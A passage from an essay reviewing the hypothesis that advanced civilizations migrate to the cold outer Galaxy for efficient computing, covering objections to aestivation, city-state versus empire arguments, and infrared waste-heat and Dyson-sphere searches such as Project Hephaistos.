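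Even then, Bennett and colleagues argue, the civilization could avoid waiting by building a large insulated box around some of the background radiation and dumping its disorder there. Because the civilization keeps control of the box, it loses nothing it could have used later. The box would have to be huge, because a cube of today's background radiation 25 kilometres on a side has only about the heat capacity of a gram of rock.

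Under this objection, a civilization still gains by waiting, but it loses nothing by being active in the meantime if it can keep its waste heat from escaping. This is hard to do, and a civilization that can't do it does lose something by computing early with stored fuel. But it loses nothing by using starlight that would otherwise escape into space, as another commenter pointed out in the discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. That alone gives sleepers a reason to build Dyson spheres now.

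Hanson's blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* adds two reasons for staying awake. A computer wastes less negentropy per step if it runs slowly, and a slow computer should start early. A civilization also has to watch for attacks.

Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized his argument fairly, though they caution that his team does not necessarily endorse Bennett's model. Sandberg and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model omits many effects of cosmic expansion, such as the thinning of the radiation that has to carry the heat away. A more realistic model might show no benefit from waiting.

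### Does the objection apply to moving?

Bennett and colleagues do not discuss migration, so applying their model to it is an inference. The model stays the same except that the heat bath gets colder with distance instead of time.

A colder place helps if a civilization has to dump its heat into the open sky. For a reservoir at 300 K, moving from a 3.5 K sky to a 2.9 K sky raises N, the number of possible erasures, by about 22%. A reservoir already at 10 K would gain 50%, but it could support only about a hundredth as many erasures. The objection therefore doesn't change the thermal benefit of migration, which is real but small.

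The objection is more damaging to the idea of leaving the inner Galaxy. As long as a civilization has unused negentropy, the temperature of the sky need not limit it, and it should go where the most negentropy is. In the exponential disk that Ćirković and Bradbury use, only about 1% of the ordinary matter lies beyond 20 kpc. A civilization that confined itself to the rim would give up the other 99%, and nearly all the starlight, for 20% more computation per joule. A small city-state might have no use for a whole galaxy, but then it is hard to see why it would cross thousands of light-years for that 20%.

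*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes models in which civilizations looking for energy tend to spread inward and may gather in the cores of galaxies.

The centre also has the coldest heat sink in the Galaxy, so it would be a better destination than the rim if cold were all that mattered. In *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, Gurses (2026) follows Bennett and colleagues in treating the disposal of entropy as the basic limit. He finds that a civilization can do better than dumping entropy into today's sky only if it has somewhere new to put it or a colder sink, such as a black hole. Larger black holes are colder, and the one at the centre of the Milky Way, with about 4 million times the mass of the Sun, has a temperature of roughly 10⁻¹⁴ K. Using it would be difficult, because a computer there would need shielding from intense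 starlight and hot gas, and heat would flow into the hole very slowly if the computer were nearly as cold.

A civilization can also find cold within its own planetary system. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, applies the migration argument at this scale, with machines moving away from their own star. A black body at 540 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would be at 12 K, compared with 278 K at the Earth's distance. At the Landauer limit, a computer that made this move would get 23 times as much computation from each joule. Garrett takes no position on whether civilizations sleep, but he points out that even a sleeping civilization needs machines running now to keep watch and make repairs.

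## Would outward migration explain the silence, and can it be tested?

Migration would explain the silence only if nearly every civilization left the inner Galaxy or stayed quiet there. Astronomers cannot yet test the idea well, because their searches would detect warm machines and the hypothesis is about cold ones.

### From migration to silence

Ćirković and Bradbury argue that we would overlook civilizations at the rim partly because of distance. An ATC 20 kiloparsecs (kpc) from the Galactic centre would be at least 39,000 light-years from us. It would see the Earth as it was long before farming, so it would have no reason to send a message. It would also be compact and would avoid broadcasting as wasteful. If it communicated at all, it might encode its signals so efficiently that we would take them for noise, or it might send physical records instead. It would also have little interest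 in talking to minds so far below its own.

Distance explains less of the silence than the other reasons do. Our radio signals have been travelling for only about a century, so they haven't reached any civilization more than about 100 light-years away, whether it lives at the rim or in our own spiral arm. A compact, efficient and uninterested civilization would be just as quiet if it had never moved, but migration would make its machines harder to see and place them far from the Solar System.

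### City-states and empires

*Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008) is mainly about the comparison of ATCs to city-states, which the 2006 paper makes briefly. It contrasts two models. An "empire-state" spreads from star to star and uses up the resources of an ever larger volume. A "city-state" stays in its home planetary system, perhaps drawing on a few neighbouring ones, and improves what it has. It might move to a better place over very long periods, but it wouldn't multiply. It would watch the rest of the Galaxy through telescopes and tiny probes.

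Ćirković thinks machines would prefer the second model because the urge to fill every available space comes from natural selection, which no longer acts on them. He also argues that conquest takes a lot of resources, that colonists would contaminate living worlds, and that a government could turn an army raised for expansion against its own citizens.

The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because selection doesn't need genes. If only some machines send copies of themselves to other stars, and the copies inherit the habit, most machines will eventually descend from those that spread.

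Both papers also appeal to human history, in which city-states have been countless and empires have numbered no more than about two dozen. Ćirković admits that this is his weakest argument. Counting states ignores their size, and in AD 100 the Roman and Han empires together held around half of humanity. Greek city-states also expanded, founding colonies around the Mediterranean and the Black Sea.

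Ćirković and Bradbury also claim that their explanation is simpler than most of its rivals. Suppose a hundred civilizations arose independently in the Milky Way. Explaining the silence by war requires every one of them, despite their unconnected histories, to have destroyed itself before leaving home. Migration instead relies on a few causes common to them all: the physics of heat, the layout of the Galaxy and a general interest in efficient computing.

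All civilizations share the same physics and the same layout of the Galaxy, but each of the hundred would have to be interested in efficiency separately, and that interest most needs explaining. Self-destruction could also have a common cause, if the laws of physics make it easy to build a weapon capable of destroying a civilization. The "rare Earth" hypothesis needs only one cause, which is that some step towards intelligence almost never happens.

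### What if one civilization stays?

Michael Hart's argument requires only one civilization that spreads, so an explanation based on preferences must have almost no exceptions. If each of a hundred civilizations independently has a 95% chance of going quiet, the chance that all of them do is about 0.6%. Each would need a 99.3% chance of going quiet for complete silence to be as likely as not. The same applies within a civilization, since a single faction could stay behind when the others leave.

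The dissenters don't have to be fast, either. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, modelled settlers whose ships have limited speed and range and who find many planetary systems unsuitable. A settlement with no suitable system in range can wait for one to drift closer, because stars move past one another at about 30 kilometres per second. Even a frontier advancing only at that speed would cross the Galaxy in about a billion years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues repeat Hart's warning against explanations that assume a permanent lack of interest in settling other stars, since we have no reason to think that all cultures behave alike at all times.

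Migration even makes staying behind more attractive, because the ATCs that left would abandon nearly all the Galaxy's resources to anyone who stayed and to every young civilization that came later.

Ćirković and Bradbury give the speed of light as a reason not to scatter. It might keep a single mind in one place, but it would not stop anyone from sending out independent copies. Ćirković mentions Parkinson's suggestion that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire, which would give them the same role as the guards in the aestivation hypothesis. But in their 2006 paper, Ćirković and Bradbury reject policing the Galaxy because it would take too many resources, and a city-state at the rim would be badly placed to try.

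A more promising reply from Ćirković and Bradbury is that there may be very few ATCs. In a model they take from the astronomer James Annis and others, gamma-ray bursts or similar disasters repeatedly wiped out complex life over much of the early Galaxy. As the disasters became rarer, a few species had time to develop the technology to survive them. In Ćirković and Bradbury's account, these survivors then moved to the rim. If there were five survivors, and each had a 95% chance of going quiet, there would be a 77% chance that all five did.

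This makes the hypothesis more plausible but leaves less silence for it to explain, because a Galaxy with five ATCs would seem fairly silent wherever they lived. Ćirković and Bradbury accept that the survivors would also be younger than we would otherwise expect, so some might not have migrated yet.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require civilizations to share a preference. If settlements eventually die out, chance can produce long-lived clusters of inhabited systems separated by large empty regions, and Earth may be in one of them. This could explain why nobody is here, but not why we detect nobody elsewhere. They cite an estimate that radio searches have covered very little of what they would need to cover, comparable to a small pool's worth of water from the ocean, so the lack of detections doesn't show that the Galaxy is empty.

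### The case for the Galactic centre

The models in which civilizations spread inward, mentioned earlier, rest on energy and travel time. Stars are much closer together near the centre, so journeys are shorter and each new settlement has more power within reach. Wright and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of the Transition from Kardashev Type II to Type III*, conclude that searches should favour the central regions of galaxies. (A Type II civilization uses the whole output of a star, and a Type III that of a galaxy.)

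*The Search for Technosignatures*, a review from May 2026, points out that the Galaxy's central black hole could be a source of power. If it were taking in gas at a thousandth of its maximum rate, the gas around it would shine as brightly as 100 million Suns. At present very little gas is falling in and it gives out far less, so a civilization would have to supply the gas.

*The Search for Technosignatures* generally favours searching places with many stars, such as the Galactic plane, the Galactic centre and globular clusters. Globular clusters are relevant to the migration hypothesis because many lie far out in the halo and they contain dense populations of long-lived stars, although they have few heavy elements for making planets. Radio astronomers searched towards the Galactic centre in 1985 and again, more thoroughly, in 2021, but found no confirmed signal.

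The central black hole could also serve as the very cold heat sink mentioned earlier. A black hole of mass M has the Hawking temperature

T = ħc³ / (8πGMk)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c the speed of light, G the gravitational constant and k Boltzmann's constant. This works out at about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K for the mass of the Sun, and the hole at the centre of the Galaxy is about 4 million times colder.

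The hole's size limits how much heat it can absorb. If a computer with a surface at 1 K completely surrounded the hole, the hole would absorb about 7 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 35 times humanity's present energy use. At the Landauer limit, the computer would get 2.7 times as much computation from each joule as it could in intergalactic space, and more than it could anywhere on the rim. But the heat flow is proportional to the fourth power of the surface temperature, so the hole would absorb less than a kilowatt from a surface at a thousandth of a kelvin.

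*Megastructures of type-III civilizations orbiting galaxies* (Osmanov 2025) considers structures well outside a galaxy. Osmanov supposes that their builders want a laboratory where the galaxy's light is no stronger than the microwave background, rather than computation that uses less energy. The paper does not mention the migration hypothesis. For the Milky Way, Osmanov puts the minimum distance at 5.5 times the radius of the disk, or about 74 kpc. Moving a structure with the mass of the Sun there would take only as much energy as the Galaxy radiates in a few hours.

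Osmanov's minimum distance is too large because he simplifies his formula in a way that makes the Galaxy's light fade in inverse proportion to distance. Far from the disk, the original formula gives the usual inverse-square law. The minimum distance is then about 19 kpc, which puts his site close to the technological zone.

Osmanov suggests finding such structures by gravitational lensing, in which an object's gravity bends the light of something behind it. Lensing would reveal the mass of a dark object but not whether anyone had built it, because a burnt-out star of the same mass would bend light in the same way.

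### What would count as evidence?

Ćirković and Bradbury predict that conventional radio searches of nearby stars will find nothing, which they call a "clear and testable prediction". So far they have been right. But the searches would also find nothing if the Galaxy were empty or civilizations died young, so the failures do not favour migration over those explanations. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2023) describes a radio search of 97 nearby galaxies, but at such distances astronomers could detect only enormously powerful transmitters, which efficient ATCs would not build.

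A better test, also from the 2006 paper, is to look for large-scale engineering at and just beyond the edges of nearby spiral galaxies. The light from these galaxies is only millions of years old, a short delay compared with the head start of nearly two billion years that older planets have had. We should find such engineering mostly at the edges if civilizations usually migrate outward, mostly near the centres if they follow energy, and in neither place if there are no civilizations.

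Finding such engineering would strongly support the hypothesis, but a failed search would prove little. Ćirković and Bradbury acknowledge that the edges of spiral galaxies are notoriously hard to observe, and the machines might be too faint to detect.

### The search for waste heat

A civilization can stop sending radio signals, but the energy it uses still has to leave as heat. In 1999 James Annis looked for a related sign, galaxies that were dimmer than their other properties implied, as they would be if Dyson spheres hid their stars. According to *Starry Messages* (2010), his results limit such cases to fewer than 1% of galaxies. Ćirković and Bradbury relied on this result when they assumed that very large-scale engineering is difficult.

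NASA's WISE satellite later mapped the sky at infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres, which let astronomers search for waste heat directly. Centauri Dreams' *G-HAT* (2015) describes a survey that found no galaxy turning 85% or more of its starlight into waste heat.

The latest limits are much stricter. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, measured 19,617 galaxies at 12 and 22 micrometres. Natural dust also glows at these wavelengths, so they calculated an upper limit on each galaxy's waste heat by assuming that all the light came from machines. For waste heat at temperatures between 150 and 600 K, the typical limit was 2 to 3% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. They conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most about one galaxy in 6,200 emits waste heat at around 300 K equal to 21% or more of that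 starlight.

Ćirković considers the lack of galactic empires weak evidence for city-states. He argues that people who believe Earth is rare must now suppose that we are alone across thousands of galaxies, a far bolder claim than that we are alone in one. But estimates of how rare intelligence is are uncertain by many powers of ten. If it is rare enough to be missing from the rest of the Milky Way, it could easily be missing from 20,000 other galaxies.

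The same surveys make the problem of dissenters worse. If each of those galaxies had produced a hundred ATCs, there would have been nearly two million of them, and fewer than about one in 600,000 could have gone on to harvest a large share of its galaxy's starlight at these temperatures. Preferences would have to be astonishingly uniform. (Dissenters who settled a galaxy without capturing much of its starlight would not show up.)

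Project Hephaistos looks for single Dyson spheres around stars closer to the Sun. Its astronomers checked about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years) for more infrared light than a star should emit. In 2024 they reported seven candidates, all red dwarfs, whose extra light was consistent with partial shells at 100 to 300 K. They later added three more candidates.

WISE has low resolution, so a distant galaxy almost directly behind a star can look like a shell around it. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) found radio sources close to three of the first seven candidates (A, B and G) in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*. They examined the source near G in detail in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) and found a background galaxy with an active black hole at its centre.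 Another astronomer had estimated that dusty galaxies of this kind are common enough to explain all seven candidates.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then checked the other nine by comparing each star's exact position with that of the infrared light. They found significant contamination for candidates B and C and weaker signs of it for A, E, F, H and J. Only candidates D and I seemed uncontaminated.

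Then the James Webb Space Telescope took sharper images of candidates D and E. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) reports that in both cases the extra light came from a galaxy within about one arcsecond of the star, too close for the earlier method to separate. Candidate I is now the only one with no known sign of contamination, but D had also looked clean in the older data, so a clean result there is weak evidence.

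None of this is strong evidence for or against migration, because the search covered only the region within 0.3 kpc of the Sun, where the hypothesis already predicts few ATCs. A confirmed Dyson sphere there would count against it, though not decisively. A real test would have to compare the inner Galaxy with the rim.

### Too cold to see

Colder objects radiate at longer wavelengths, and the WISE searches stop at 22 micrometres. The table compares shells that each capture all the light of a Sun-like star.

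| Temperature of the shell | Radius (au) | Wavelength at which it is brightest | Brightness at 22 micrometres, compared with the 300 K shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.7 | 10 micrometres | 1 |
| 30 K | 172 | 100 micrometres | 1/37,000 |
| 3.5 K | 12,700 | 0.8 millimetres | effectively zero |

Huang and colleagues cite a 2016 study by the astronomer Brian Lacki, who showed that a civilization enclosing an entire galaxy at far below 100 K would still stand out in microwave surveys. But a city-state is vastly smaller, and a single 30 K shell around a Sun-like star 12 kpc away would be more than a hundred times too faint for IRAS, the satellite that surveyed the sky at 100 micrometres in 1983. Astronomers would also have to tell it apart from ordinary cold dust. Even warm shells could escape the galaxy surveys. The typical limit that Huang and colleagues set would allow 500 million of them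 around Sun-like stars at the edge of a spiral galaxy.

Ćirković and Bradbury are inconsistent about how visible ATCs should be. They explain the silence by saying that compactness and efficiency would make ATCs "systematically hard to detect from afar". But they later recommend searching for Dyson spheres and similar projects in the infrared as the approach most likely to succeed, because ATCs would be visible there unless they took great trouble to hide.

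Ćirković runs into the same difficulty when he argues that an efficient civilization would be nearly invisible. He compares a wasteful one to a city with badly designed street lamps, whose stray light is visible from space. But he also defines an ATC as a civilization that uses all the energy of its home system, and such a civilization must radiate as much heat as its star gives out. Greater efficiency would let it do more computing with that energy but wouldn't reduce the heat it has to release. It can be faint only if it uses little power, and it would be hard for WISE to see only if it is faint or its radiators are cold.

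The infrared searches therefore look for the machines with the least reason to migrate. No present survey could detect the very cold computers that would benefit from operating at the Galaxy's rim.
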